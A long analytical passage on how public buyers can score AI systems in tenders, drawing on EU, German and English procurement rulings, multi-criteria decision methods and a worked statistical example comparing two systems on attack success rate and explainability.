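AI developers who publish safety results for their own systems choose the test, the settings and often the judge. A buyer who converts those results directly into points comes close to letting suppliers grade themselves. xAI, for instance, has changed how it defines a lie in its honesty test. A private rating body may take such results on trust, as the AI Safety Index does, but a public buyer in the EU who awarded points on that basis would risk the objection that succeeded in *EVN and Wienstrom*.

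An AI supplier has an advantage over a bus operator because a buyer with access to the finished model can repeat a test on it, whereas nobody can inspect the atmosphere on a bus service that hasn't started. Suppose Q's supplier claims an attack success rate of 2% when the true rate is 6%. The buyer repeats the supplier's test on 200 goals and rejects the claim if nine or more attacks succeed. This rule would reject the false claim about 85% of the time and a truthful claim of 2% only about 2% of the time. These figures assume independent goals and a judge that makes no errors.

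The EU court expected buyers to rely on information and proof from the bidders, as long as they could check it effectively, so a buyer may not have to repeat a supplier's test. The supplier could hand over the complete record of the test, and the buyer's own judge could review a sample of the answers. The buyer still wouldn't know which other tests the supplier ran and left out.

Some claims are closer to the bus companies' marks. During a tender, a buyer can't verify a supplier's promise that future versions will be as honest as the current one, even if the promise is sincere. The buyer can still put the promise in the contract, with penalties, but has a weak case for giving it points.

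Suppliers can also change a claim when the buyer questions it. Northern Care Alliance, an NHS hospital trust in Greater Manchester, received twelve bids in 2025 for a contract to treat digestive diseases. Bidders offered discounts from the standard NHS prices, and all twelve confirmed theirs when the trust first asked. Ten days later, the trust told the bidders that their discounts were so large that it doubted they had understood the requirements, and invited them to confirm or resubmit. Seven lowered their discounts, four kept them the same and one raised them.

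The trust then estimated the cost of the service from its own data. It found that seven bidders would probably lose money at the prices offered, and questioned those seven again. The Independent Patient Choice and Procurement Panel reviews disputes over health contracts in England. Its *Review of a proposed contract award* (2026) found nothing unlawful in these checks, but did find a fault in how the trust had scored quality.

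### School grades without a key

Even when a supplier's claims are true, someone has to decide how good they are. Buyers usually give panels a scale, such as 0 to 4 or poor to excellent. Courts disagree about how fully buyers must explain in advance what earns each grade.

The Vergabekammer Nordbayern, a Bavarian procurement tribunal, took a strict view in its *Beschluss vom 17.03.2017* (2017). It required buyers to announce how they would work out the points for each criterion, down to the sub-criteria of sub-criteria, in enough detail for bidders to recognise what the buyer preferred.

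Less than three weeks later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more relaxed position. According to the procurement lawyer Schröder (2017), the ruling normally lets a buyer grade quality as a school grades essays, and attach points to the grades, without explaining what each grade requires. The description of the work must still make the requirements clear enough.

The judges were thinking of tenders in which bidders submit a plan for solving a problem. If the buyer had to describe an excellent plan beforehand, it would have to do much of the bidders' work itself. Bidders would also include whatever the buyer described to score well, so their plans would reveal less about their own ideas.

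This reasoning suits explainability quite well. A buyer may know that its staff need to understand why a system rejected an application, but not whether a list of factors, a worked example or a written summary would serve them best. It could ask suppliers for proposals and grade what they submit. If it announced that an excellent explanation lists the three most important factors, every supplier would list three, whether or not those factors drove the decision.

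A panel with undefined grades can change its idea of excellence after seeing who offers what. German law relies on a later check to limit this. Schröder reports that review bodies can compare the bids and examine whether the grades are plausible and put no bidder at a disadvantage. The Bavarian Supreme Court (BayObLG) repeated this test in *Verletzung der Dokumentationspflicht im Vergabeverfahren* (2025) and stressed that buyers must document their evaluations so that bidders and review bodies can follow them. If P and Q both offer a list of factors with no reasons, and only Q gets a "good", the buyer needs an explanation on file.

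The Federal Court also left open whether, in exceptional cases such as a complex purchase with many-layered criteria, a buyer might have to say more about what it expects. Buying an AI system scored on honesty, robustness and explainability could plausibly be such a case, so a buyer can't be certain that a court would accept grades without further explanation.

### 637 ways to be excellent

The long definitions that Northern Care Alliance had written for its grades caused the trouble. Seven quality questions made up 70% of the total score and price the other 30%. A panel scored each quality answer from 0 to 4. To earn a 3 ("Good"), an answer had to meet the required standard on every point and provide evidence that the bidder would deliver. The definition of a 4 ("Excellent") was long and used "and/or" repeatedly. It mentioned an excellent degree of confidence, exceeding requirements, exceeding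 expectations, good evidence, detail, certainty of delivery and several kinds of added value.

Three elements joined by "and/or" can be satisfied in 7 ways (2³ − 1) and four in 15 (2⁴ − 1), so the number of combinations grows quickly. The Independent Patient Choice and Procurement Panel counted 637 combinations that would qualify for a score of 4.

Endocare, which had provided the service since 2017, came fourth. The trust told it that some answers had scored 3 because they did not exceed requirements or expectations. The trust had in effect applied a narrower definition of a 4 than the one bidders had read. Under the published definition, an answer could earn a 4 without exceeding requirements or expectations if it inspired an excellent degree of confidence, fitted the trust's needs, was well evidenced, and was of a quality that made delivery very certain.

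If the trust converted scores to points in proportion, raising a score from 3 (good) to 4 (excellent) added a quarter of the question's weight, or 3.75 points on the service management question. Doing so on all seven questions would have added 17.5 points out of 100.

The trust argued that it had treated all bidders alike and that its evaluators had independently chosen the same score about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement was probably chance. The Independent Patient Choice and Procurement Panel said that even a consistent interpretation was unlawful if it differed from what the trust had told bidders. It also doubted that the evaluators had shared an accurate understanding of the scale, since their training hadn't covered it.

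Endocare's other complaints about quality scoring failed. For example, it objected that the trust's feedback mentioned specialist training modules that the tender documents didn't require. The panel said the modules were only examples of what could have raised the score, not hidden criteria. Similarly, an AI buyer could tell a losing supplier that a test on real users would have strengthened its answer on explainability, as long as the buyer hadn't treated such a test as compulsory.

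The panel thought the wrong definition had probably affected the choice of supplier, though it didn't calculate a new ranking. It advised the trust to rescore all the bids using the published definitions. The trust could return to an earlier stage of the procurement if it concluded that it couldn't apply its own definition of a 4 consistently, or that bidders would have answered differently had the definition been clearer. The panel's advice isn't legally binding but is highly persuasive, according to Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell*.

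The fault was the gap between the published definition and the one in use, so it does not follow that bare grades are safer than defined ones. A shorter definition would have made that gap easier to avoid. For explainability, a buyer might say that an answer earns a 4 if staff could use the explanation to find an error without help. Evaluators would still disagree about some answers, but they would all be judging the same thing.

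### What judges count as a manifest error

If a losing bidder argues that its answer deserved a higher mark, English courts will intervene only if the buyer made a "manifest error". The law firm Trowers & Hamlins describes this as a high hurdle, broadly equivalent to irrationality, and notes that the court's role isn't to re-mark every answer. Judges allow the buyer what they call a margin of appreciation, within which its score stands even if the judge would have given a different one.

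German tribunals take a similar approach. In its *Beschluss vom 11.10.2017* (2017), the Vergabekammer Nordbayern said it would check whether the buyer had followed the prescribed procedure, established the facts fully and correctly, kept to its own rules and avoided irrelevant considerations, but would not replace the buyer's assessment with its own.

Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Buyers choose evaluators for their knowledge of the subject, which judges seldom have. Often there is also no single correct mark, because two competent people can reasonably give the same explanation a 3 and a 4. A judge who re-marked it would only add a third opinion, and every losing supplier would then have a reason to ask for a re-mark.

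Courts tolerate debatable judgments of quality, but not factual mistakes. Suppose a panel gives system Q a 2 for explainability because it finds the explanations hard to follow. Q's supplier would have little chance in court. The supplier would have a real case if the panel gave the 2 because it thought Q produced explanations only in English, when the bid said it produced them in six languages. Courts are therefore a reasonable check on whether evaluators read the bids properly, but a poor one on whether their scores measure the attribute.

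### A stair climber and a stair lift

In *Braceurself Limited v NHS England* (High Court, 2022), two companies bid for a seven-year contract to provide orthodontic services in part of Hampshire. Evaluators scored each answer from 0 to 4, judging each bid separately, and then met to agree on a final score. Braceurself, which already held the contract, scored 80.25% in total and lost to its rival, which scored 82.5%.

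One question was partly about access to the premises, and the evaluators gave Braceurself's answer a 3 after misunderstanding two parts of it. Braceurself's clinic was on the first floor, and the company proposed a stair climber for patients who couldn't use the stairs. The evaluators mistook this for a stair lift, which is fixed in place and less flexible. They also thought the company planned to treat some patients at another site with poorer equipment, but it had offered that site only in case of fire or flood.

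The judge found that these were plain misunderstandings of the bid, and that the answer should have scored a 4. The correction was worth 2.5 percentage points:

| | Braceurself | Rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 80.25% | 82.5% | Rival leads by 2.25 |
| Answer raised from 3 to 4 | 82.75% | 82.5% | Braceurself leads by 0.25 |

Braceurself had challenged its rival's scores as well as its own. Its challenges to five other scores failed, as the law firm Burges Salmon (2022) reports, so a single scoring step on one question decided who should have won.

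Braceurself needed 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.9 of a step to draw level, so its rival would still have won if evaluators could have given the answer 3.8. But the scale allowed only whole numbers, and the difference between a 3 and a 4 was worth more than the gap between the bidders. A buyer can calculate the value of one step on each question before the tender. If one step on explainability is worth 2.5 points and the leading systems finish 1 point apart, the winner depends on a distinction that the panel may not be able to make reliably.

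### How one misreading spreads

One evaluator made the mistake about the stair climber. According to Local Government Lawyer, the others accepted it and lowered their scores when they met to agree on a mark. Consensus meetings, also called moderation, have this weakness because evaluators' errors are no longer independent after a discussion, so they may not cancel out.

Averaging the original marks might still have left Braceurself behind. If one of three evaluators had given a 3 because of the mistake and the other two had given a 4, the average would have been 3.67. That would have added about 1.7 points to Braceurself's total, leaving it 0.6 points behind. A meeting could have corrected the error completely if someone had looked up the relevant passage in the bid, but the actual meeting gave the error full effect.

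Moderation therefore works best when evaluators give reasons for their scores. Each evaluator could note the passage or test result that led to a score, and the moderator could settle factual disagreements before the panel discusses scores. For AI systems, this would catch an evaluator who confuses a model's written reasoning with a tested explanation method, unless the whole panel shares that misconception.

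Written reasons also let a losing bidder find mistakes in the scoring. In another health dispute described by Ward Hadaway, the buyer failed to give the bidder Barkhill the scoring justifications, the evaluation criteria used and the evaluators' identities. The health panel considered this failure serious enough to have affected the outcome, because Barkhill might have made a better case with the records. It advised the buyer to go back to the point where Barkhill first complained.

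### Right about the score, but no damages

Braceurself didn't get the contract despite its success. Its lawsuit had at first blocked the award, but in 2019 a judge lifted the block and the rival got the contract. The judge's main reason was that damages would be an adequate remedy if Braceurself won. The company claimed £4.7 million in lost profit, plus its bid costs and loss of goodwill.

English courts award damages for a breach of procurement rules only if the breach is "sufficiently serious", a condition that comes from EU law. In a 2017 dispute between EnergySolutions and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the Supreme Court confirmed that this condition applies to mistakes in tenders. Judges weigh factors such as the importance of the principle breached, the clarity of the rule, whether the buyer acted deliberately and how it behaved afterwards.

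Braceurself argued that it had lost a contract it should have won because of the error, and that nothing in procurement could be more serious than choosing the wrong bidder. It relied on the High Court's 2016 judgment in the EnergySolutions case, which treated scoring breaches in that case as sufficiently serious if they changed the result. NHS England answered that it had made one mistake, about one item in a longer list, in a well-run tender. If causing a loss were always enough, there would be no purpose in requiring a breach to be serious.

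The High Court refused damages. The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that this left Braceurself essentially without a remedy for an error that had lost it a valuable contract. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal in *Braceurself Ltd v NHS England* (2024). Lord Justice Coulson remarked that the test doesn't fit easily into disputes over public contracts, and that the Procurement Act 2023 hasn't changed it.

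The result is harsh for the losing company, whose loss is the same whether or not the error was serious. But there is some logic in separating an error's seriousness from its effect. Whether a one-step error decides a tender depends on how close the scores are, which is a poor indication of how carefully the evaluators worked. The same misreading would have changed nothing if the bidders had been 10 points apart.

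English judges treat deliberate misconduct differently, and they probably do the same for errors on a much larger scale. In *Consultant Connect* (2022), the buyer had manipulated the process to favour one bidder, and the High Court readily found the breaches sufficiently serious. In a dispute over railway contracts worth £1.8 billion, Network Rail accepted that choosing the wrong bidder would be serious enough for damages.

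Since the Braceurself ruling, losing bidders have had a new argument for keeping a contract blocked until trial. They can now argue that the prospect of damages is a poor reason to let the buyer sign, because a court might find an error but award nothing for it. The losing company made this argument in *Millbrook Healthcare v Devon County Council* (2025), and the High Court acknowledged that there was scope for it in *International SOS v Secretary of State for Defence* (2025). A buyer who can't show how its panel reached a close score may face a long delay, even if it would never have to pay damages.

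## Trials of scoring procedures for buyers

Courts can make a buyer follow its published scoring method, but they don't decide whether another method would have chosen a better system. Researchers have studied that question by building new scoring models with buyers and by ranking the same AI systems in several ways.

### A drone tender scored twice

Lehtonen and Virtanen (2022), in *Choosing the most economically advantageous tender using a multi-criteria decision analysis approach*, went back to a tender in which the Finnish Defence Forces had bought small drones. The original formula gave up to 140 points:

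60 × lowest price / price + 40 × quality / best quality + 30 × field test / 30 + 10 × lowest life-cycle cost / life-cycle cost

All of these terms are relative except the field test. Four bids qualified:

| | Green | Blue | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price (€ million) | 10.5 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 12.6 |
| Quality points | 1,074 | 1,053 | 926 | 1,028 |
| Field test, out of 30 | 20 | 19 | 19.5 | 16 |
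| Life-cycle cost (€ thousand a year) | 486 | 559 | 726 | 500 |

In March 2020, five people, two of whom had drafted the original tender, met for half a day to build an additive value function, a weighted sum in which a curve turns each bid's performance into a score. They drew the curves by bisection, picking the level halfway in value between the worst and the best, then doing the same for each half. A buyer of AI systems might value cutting the attack success rate from 20% to 8% as much as cutting it from 8% to 0%. A rate of 8% would then score 50, and straight lines between these points would give P 75 and Q 62.5.

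Each curve took about 20 minutes. The group's price curve was fairly flat among cheap bids and fell steeply near the budget limit. The quality curve rose slowly and then steeply, because the group cared most about getting the best performance available. The other two were straight lines. Swing weighting took another 15 minutes and gave very different weights from the original ones:

| | Original weight | Share of original score differences | New weight |
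|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 43% | 75% | 20% |
| Quality | 29% | 11% | 40% |
| Field test | 21% | 7% | 24% |
| Life-cycle cost | 7% | 6% | 16% |

Price originally had so much influence because the most expensive bid cost nearly three times as much as the cheapest, while even the bid with the lowest quality score had 86% as many quality points as the best one.

Green was the best bid on every criterion, so it won under both models. Second place went from Black in the original model to Blue in the new one. The change in weights alone can explain this swap. With straight lines in place of all four curves, Blue still beats Black by 0.63 to 0.60 under the new weights, and Black beats Blue by 0.65 to 0.46 under the original ones.

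Lehtonen and Virtanen conclude that the new model represents the buyer's preferences better. However, they assume that the workshop answers were the buyer's real preferences, and a second workshop might have given different answers. The group also knew the bids, and the scales ran from the worst bid to the best, which makes the scoring relative, so a new bid could still reverse the order of two others. For a live tender, they suggest inventing plausible bids from market research and setting the scales by their range. They also wonder whether the quality curve would have kept its shape if the scale had started at zero points.

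Another difficulty is that a procedure can accurately record a buyer's preferences even if they aren't the ones the public would want. Officials lose little by spending their whole budget and a lot by exceeding it, so their price curve was flat where a saving would still have helped the government as a whole. The trial's clearest result is that building the model took about one person-day of the participants' time, excluding the researchers' time.

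### Ten simulated diagnostic tools

The AI trials are further from a real purchase. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) simulated a medical institution choosing among ten AI diagnostic tools on accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost. They ranked the tools under four sets of weights with five methods: the weighted sum, AHP, TOPSIS, VIKOR and PROMETHEE. VIKOR balances a system's overall shortfall from the best available scores against its worst shortfall on any one criterion.

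Running several methods helps check whether the winner depends on the formula. For P and Q it does, because with equal weights TOPSIS ranked P higher, while the weighted sum of absolute scores ranked Q higher. But a simulation doesn't test the scores themselves. Even if all five methods ranked the same tool first, a hospital still wouldn't know whether the transparency score reflected what its doctors can understand.

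*Trustworthiness evaluation of Large language models using multi-criteria decision making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) ranks language models on fairness and four other aspects of trust. It uses a "hesitant fuzzy" version of AHP, which lets judges give several values when they can't settle on one, so their doubt is recorded but not resolved.

### Honesty and explainability as partners

Confiance.ai, a French programme on AI for safety-critical systems, has designed a scoring method for criteria that depend on one another. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues hold that nobody can strictly measure trustworthiness, because there is no reference quantity to compare it with. They divide it into a tree of attributes, measure the attributes at the ends of the branches, and convert each result to a scale from 0 to 1. They recommend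 doing the conversion with MACBETH, which builds an interval scale from verbal judgements about how much better one level is than another.

Building the tree requires some arbitrary decisions. Explainability, for example, could belong under ethics or under interaction with users, and the programme picked one. If a buyer gives each branch a fixed weight and divides it among that branch's attributes, moving explainability to the other branch would change its weight.

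To combine the scores, Mattioli and colleagues propose the Choquet integral, the formula that Campello and colleagues used to discount overlapping criteria. It can also reward criteria that are worth more together than apart. For two criteria, it is

total = lower score + (higher score − lower score) × value of the higher criterion alone

Suppose a buyer thinks explanations are nearly worthless from a dishonest system. It sets the value of perfect honesty alone at 0.4, perfect explainability alone at 0.1, and both together at 1. With scores out of 100:

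| Honesty | Explainability | Weighted sum, equal weights | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | 40 + 40 × 0.4 = 56 |
| 40 | 80 | 60 | 40 + 40 × 0.1 = 44 |

The weighted sum can't tell these systems apart, whereas the Choquet integral puts the dishonest system with fluent explanations last.

The buyer has to answer many more questions with this formula, because it needs a value for every combination of criteria, which means 2 numbers for two criteria and 62 for six. The formula also compares scores across criteria, so 60 for honesty must be as good as 60 for explainability. The programme's aggregation step was still a work in progress in 2023, so this is an untested design for ranking systems. A buyer with only one such pair could merge the two into a single criterion, such as explanations that are both clear and true, which Lehtonen and Virtanen mention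 as another remedy.

### LIME's 98.5%

*A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) presents a tool for choosing among methods such as LIME and SHAP. The tool ranks them in ten ways and combines the rankings by Borda count. The paper tests the result by varying the weights twenty times for each way of ranking, for a total of 200 runs.

In one use case, 70 people aged 18 to 22 looked at explanations of why a model had flagged images as hateful. They rated the three methods that produced the explanations from 1 to 7 on five statements. LIME came first in all ten rankings and in 98.5% of the runs with altered weights.

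All of those runs used the same ratings, so if respondents had given LIME an extra point because its pictures looked clear, every run would have included that point. The statement with the most weight, 0.476, was about whether the explanation gave people more confidence in the model's decision, so an explanation that made them trust a wrong decision would have scored well. A method that leads on every rating will pass almost any test of this kind, whether or not the ratings measure anything useful. Testing validity would have required a different experiment, such as counting how many of the model's mistakes people caught with each method.

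The tool also varies the weights only narrowly, despite its 200 runs. It adds the same amount, from −0.4 to +0.4, to every weight and then rescales the weights to add up to 1, so large changes push them towards equality. In a finance case with 23 metrics, where equal weights would be 0.043 each, the heaviest metric's weight was 0.050 at one extreme and 0.036 at the other.

In that finance case, SHAP ranked first with the original weights, but LIME ranked first in 81.5% of the runs with altered weights and SHAP in 15%. *A Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Approach for the Selection of Explainable AI Methods* therefore calls LIME the more dependable choice. The runs mostly show that LIME ranks first when the metrics count about equally, so a buyer with good reasons for unequal weights would have no cause to switch to LIME.

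The original weights had no such reasons behind them, because they came from CRITIC, a formula that gives more weight to metrics on which the options differ widely and which overlap little with the others. CRITIC is objective in that nobody chooses the weights, but it can give little weight to an important metric if the options score similarly on it. In a third case, on diabetes, metrics on which all the methods scored the same got a weight of zero. The weights also depend on which options are compared, so adding one can change them.

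Many studies don't report even a limited sensitivity test. *Structuring Multi-Criteria Decision Approaches for Public Procurement* (2025) reviewed 74 studies of scoring methods in public construction and found limited use of sensitivity analysis. AHP was the most common technique.

### Thresholds and vetoes

No choice of weights in a sum can guarantee that an unsafe system loses. System L (95 for honesty, 95 for explainability, 5 for robustness) beat system M (60 on all three). A minimum robustness score of 20 would have excluded L before the scores were added.

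A veto depends on the gap between two systems' scores. Under a veto of 40 points on robustness, L can't rank above any system that beats it by more than that, so M's 55-point lead prevents L from ranking above M. But if every rival scored below 45 for robustness, the veto wouldn't apply and L could still win. A buyer who wants to exclude unsafe systems regardless of the competition needs a threshold.

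Thresholds turn small measurement errors into exclusions. Suppose the buyer allows an attack success rate of up to 5% and tests each system on 500 independent goals, with a judge that makes no mistakes. P, with a true rate of 4%, would have about an 11% chance of failing, and Q, with a true rate of 6%, would have about a 20% chance of passing. Under a weighted sum, the same sampling error would move each system's total by a few points.

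A buyer can soften this by excluding a system only when the test shows with reasonable confidence that it breaks the limit, and by retesting systems close to the limit. But some systems slightly over the limit will then get through.

A threshold also changes how much each criterion still in the sum affects the total. Suppose the buyer scores robustness from 0% to 20% but excludes any system above 8%. Every remaining system then has at least 60 points for robustness. With equal weights, robustness can now move the totals by at most 20 points and explainability by 50, so robustness counts for less among the remaining systems than the buyer announced. That may be reasonable if the threshold has already removed the worst risks, but the buyer should choose it deliberately. Thresholds also remove some of the poor bids that cause rank reversals, as the Dutch tenders showed.

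### Outranking

ELECTRE, a family of methods that Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, puts vetoes into a system of pairwise votes. In a simple version, one system outranks another if two things are true:

- The criteria on which it is at least as good carry enough weight together, say 60%.
- The other system doesn't beat it by more than the veto on any criterion.

With equal weights, L is at least as good as M on two of the three criteria, or 67% of the weight, but the veto prevents it from outranking M. M is at least as good as L on only 33% of the weight, too little to outrank L, so the method leaves the two unranked. This result is sensible when one system is excellent but easy to attack and the other is mediocre throughout, though it is inconvenient for a buyer who has to award a contract.

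These methods also let the buyer ignore small differences, but a slight change in the limit for what counts as small can change the result. If a gap of up to 10 points counts as a tie, Q is as good as P on robustness and better on explainability, so Q outranks P. If the limit is 9 points, each system is better on one criterion and neither outranks the other.

PROMETHEE II always produces a full ranking. It ranks systems by how strongly each one beats the others minus how strongly the others beat it, so the order depends on which systems are compared. If any lead on a criterion counts as a full win and the criteria have equal weights, P and Q tie. Adding a third system with a rate of 5% and an explainability score of 50 puts P first, because P beats it on both criteria and Q beats it on only one.

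Lehtonen and Virtanen object to outranking because of this risk of rank reversal. They also argue that its weights have no clear meaning and that buyers find the limits hard to set. A weight in ELECTRE is a number of votes and doesn't specify how many points of explainability make up for a point of robustness. For most buyers, a threshold followed by a weighted sum is easier to explain and check. Outranking is more useful as a second opinion, because it identifies pairs of systems whose order depends on whether a strength can make up for a serious weakness.

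### What buyers' guides recommend

The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD) finances public projects and sets purchasing rules for them. Its *Application of Rated Criteria* (2026) took effect in September. In large competitive tenders, criteria other than price must normally make up at least half the score. The buyer has to settle the whole method before inviting bids. It should also define what each grade means for each criterion and name the evidence bidders must supply, which could prevent disputes like the one over the 637 ways to be rated excellent.

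EBRD's advice on weights is weaker. Its example compares four criteria in pairs and counts how often each one wins. The criteria win 3, 2, 1 and 0 times, and the suggested weights are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. EBRD tells buyers to consider how much more important one criterion is than another, but not to consider the range of performance over which they are comparing them. The Finnish trial suggests that this range matters, because price had three quarters of the influence there with less than half of the weight.

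The EBRD method also reintroduces relative scoring. Evaluators may first score each bid on its own and then review the scores against one another, whereas British evaluators should mark each bid only against the criteria. The worked example then divides each bidder's quality total by the best one. The winner leads the runner-up by 4.21 points on quality and trails by 2.73 on price. A new bidder with a perfect quality score would cut the quality lead to 3.2, so the winner would still beat the runner-up, but a narrower overall lead might be reversed.

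The two guides disagree about how to combine evaluators' marks. The UK government wants a consensus score that isn't simply an average. EBRD prefers that evaluators discuss only the outliers, such as marks more than 2 points from the average, and then take the mean. With that limit, evaluators would not discuss a one-point misreading like the one in the Braceurself case, and averaging would reduce its effect but not remove it.

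As an alternative to scoring prices relative to other bids, the UK government suggests dividing each bid's price by its quality score and choosing the lowest result. Other bids don't affect this figure, but it assumes that a quality score of zero means no quality at all. Suppose bids of £80 and £105 score 40 and 50 for quality. The first wins because it costs £2.00 per quality point and the second costs £2.10. If the panel had marked both bids 20 points lower, the second would win, at £3.50 per point against £4.00 for the first.

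Both guides urge caution about thresholds. The UK government asks buyers to consider whether a requirement is important enough to justify rejecting a bid that fails it, whatever the bid's other benefits. It also describes a procedure in which every bid above a quality threshold competes on price alone. This suits buyers who don't care about quality beyond the threshold. Buyers who used it for robustness would treat a system that barely passes the same as one that hardly ever fails.

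Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* recommends looking at robustness, including known ways a model fails, and at explainability where decisions affect citizens. It also tells buyers to agree on what terms such as "accuracy" mean. For example, a fraud detector can be right about most of the people it flags and still miss most of the fraud. For purchases of innovative systems, it recommends access to a trial environment, where a buyer could repeat a supplier's tests. It leaves the weights, scales and formula to the buyer. One suggested criterion combines explainability with the choice of algorithm, training data and readiness for audits, so a supplier with good paperwork could score well even if its explanations help nobody.

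### Can a contract pin down explainability?

In *Procurement tools for AI regulation by contract*, Sanchez-Graells doubts that buyers can include explainability in a tender at all under EU procurement law. A buyer can't simply ask for an "explainable" system, because bidders need to know how their offers will be compared. The buyer could require an explanation for each output, but would then have to specify the kind of explanation and the information it must contain, and experts dispute most of the available explanation techniques. A threshold for explainability has the same problem, since the buyer must be able to justify exactly why a rejected system fell short.

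Buyers could rely on technical standards instead. Sanchez-Graells warns that industry may write those standards, which would leave suppliers regulating themselves. EU law also requires buyers to let bidders show that they meet a specification by equivalent means, which makes it harder to insist on one technique.

Moving the requirement into the contract postpones the difficulty. At the award stage, the buyer can only ask suppliers to promise to comply, which creates the risk of choosing "the best liar". If the winner later breaks its promise, the buyer may get only financial compensation and may depend on the system too much to end the contract quickly.

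These objections are strongest when a buyer tries to describe the explanation itself. A buyer can avoid some of them by instead scoring how well its staff perform a task using the explanations, such as by measuring the percentage of planted errors they catch. Suppliers could then use any technique they liked, and the buyer could verify the result before the award. However, this covers only one purpose of explanations. The buyer would need another test to show whether a rejected applicant could understand the decision well enough to appeal.

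### A procedure for P and Q

Suppose the explainability scores of 60 and 80 come from such a test, so that staff catch 60% of planted errors with P's explanations and 80% with Q's. A buyer could compare the two systems as follows:

1. Set the thresholds. The buyer's present system has an attack success rate of 20%, and staff catch 40% of planted errors without any explanation. The buyer excludes a system if the tests show with 95% confidence that it is worse than either figure.
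2. Set the anchors. Robustness runs from 20% (0 points) to 0% (100 points), and explainability from no errors caught to all of them. The buyer also announces the types of attack, the number of tries and how it will check the judge.
3. Set the weights by swing weighting, before scoring any system. The panel gives the robustness swing 100 points. Most members give the explainability swing 60, and one gives it 40. The buyer uses 60, which makes the weights 0.625 and 0.375, and keeps the 40 for the sensitivity check.
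4. Try the method on invented bids, written by someone who doesn't know the market. A system with an attack success rate of 1% and 45% of errors caught gets 76.3 points. Another with 8% and 95% gets 73.1. If the panel would rather have the second, it should reconsider its weights now.
5. Define a clear win. The leader must be ahead under every weight that the panel proposed, and by more than the margin of error. The buyer announces what happens otherwise.
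6. Test each system on 1,500 goals and 200 planted errors, and run a second judge on the same answers.

Both systems pass the thresholds. Q gets 73.8 points and P gets 72.5, for a lead of 1.25 before rounding. If the tests are independent, the gap in explainability has a standard error of about 4.5 points. The gap in robustness has one of about 4.0. The margin of error on Q's lead is then

1.96 × √((0.375 × 4.5)² + (0.625 × 4.0)²) = 5.9 points

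The lead is far smaller than the margin of error, and it reverses under the other panel member's weights, with P ahead by 74.3 to 72.9. The result is "no clear winner". Q's original 75 to 70 win with equal weights would also have been within the margin of error, and mistakes by the judge would widen that margin further.

The UK government's guidance allows for this outcome. A buyer can add a final stage for bids whose totals fall within a stated range of each other, as long as it publishes the process in advance. More of the same tests would be a poor choice for that stage, because the panel would still disagree about the weights, and shrinking the margin of error to 1.25 points would take about 22 times as many tests, or 33,000 goals and 4,400 planted errors for each system. The buyer would do better to choose on price, if price isn't already in the score, or to have its staff use both systems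 for a month on their own work.
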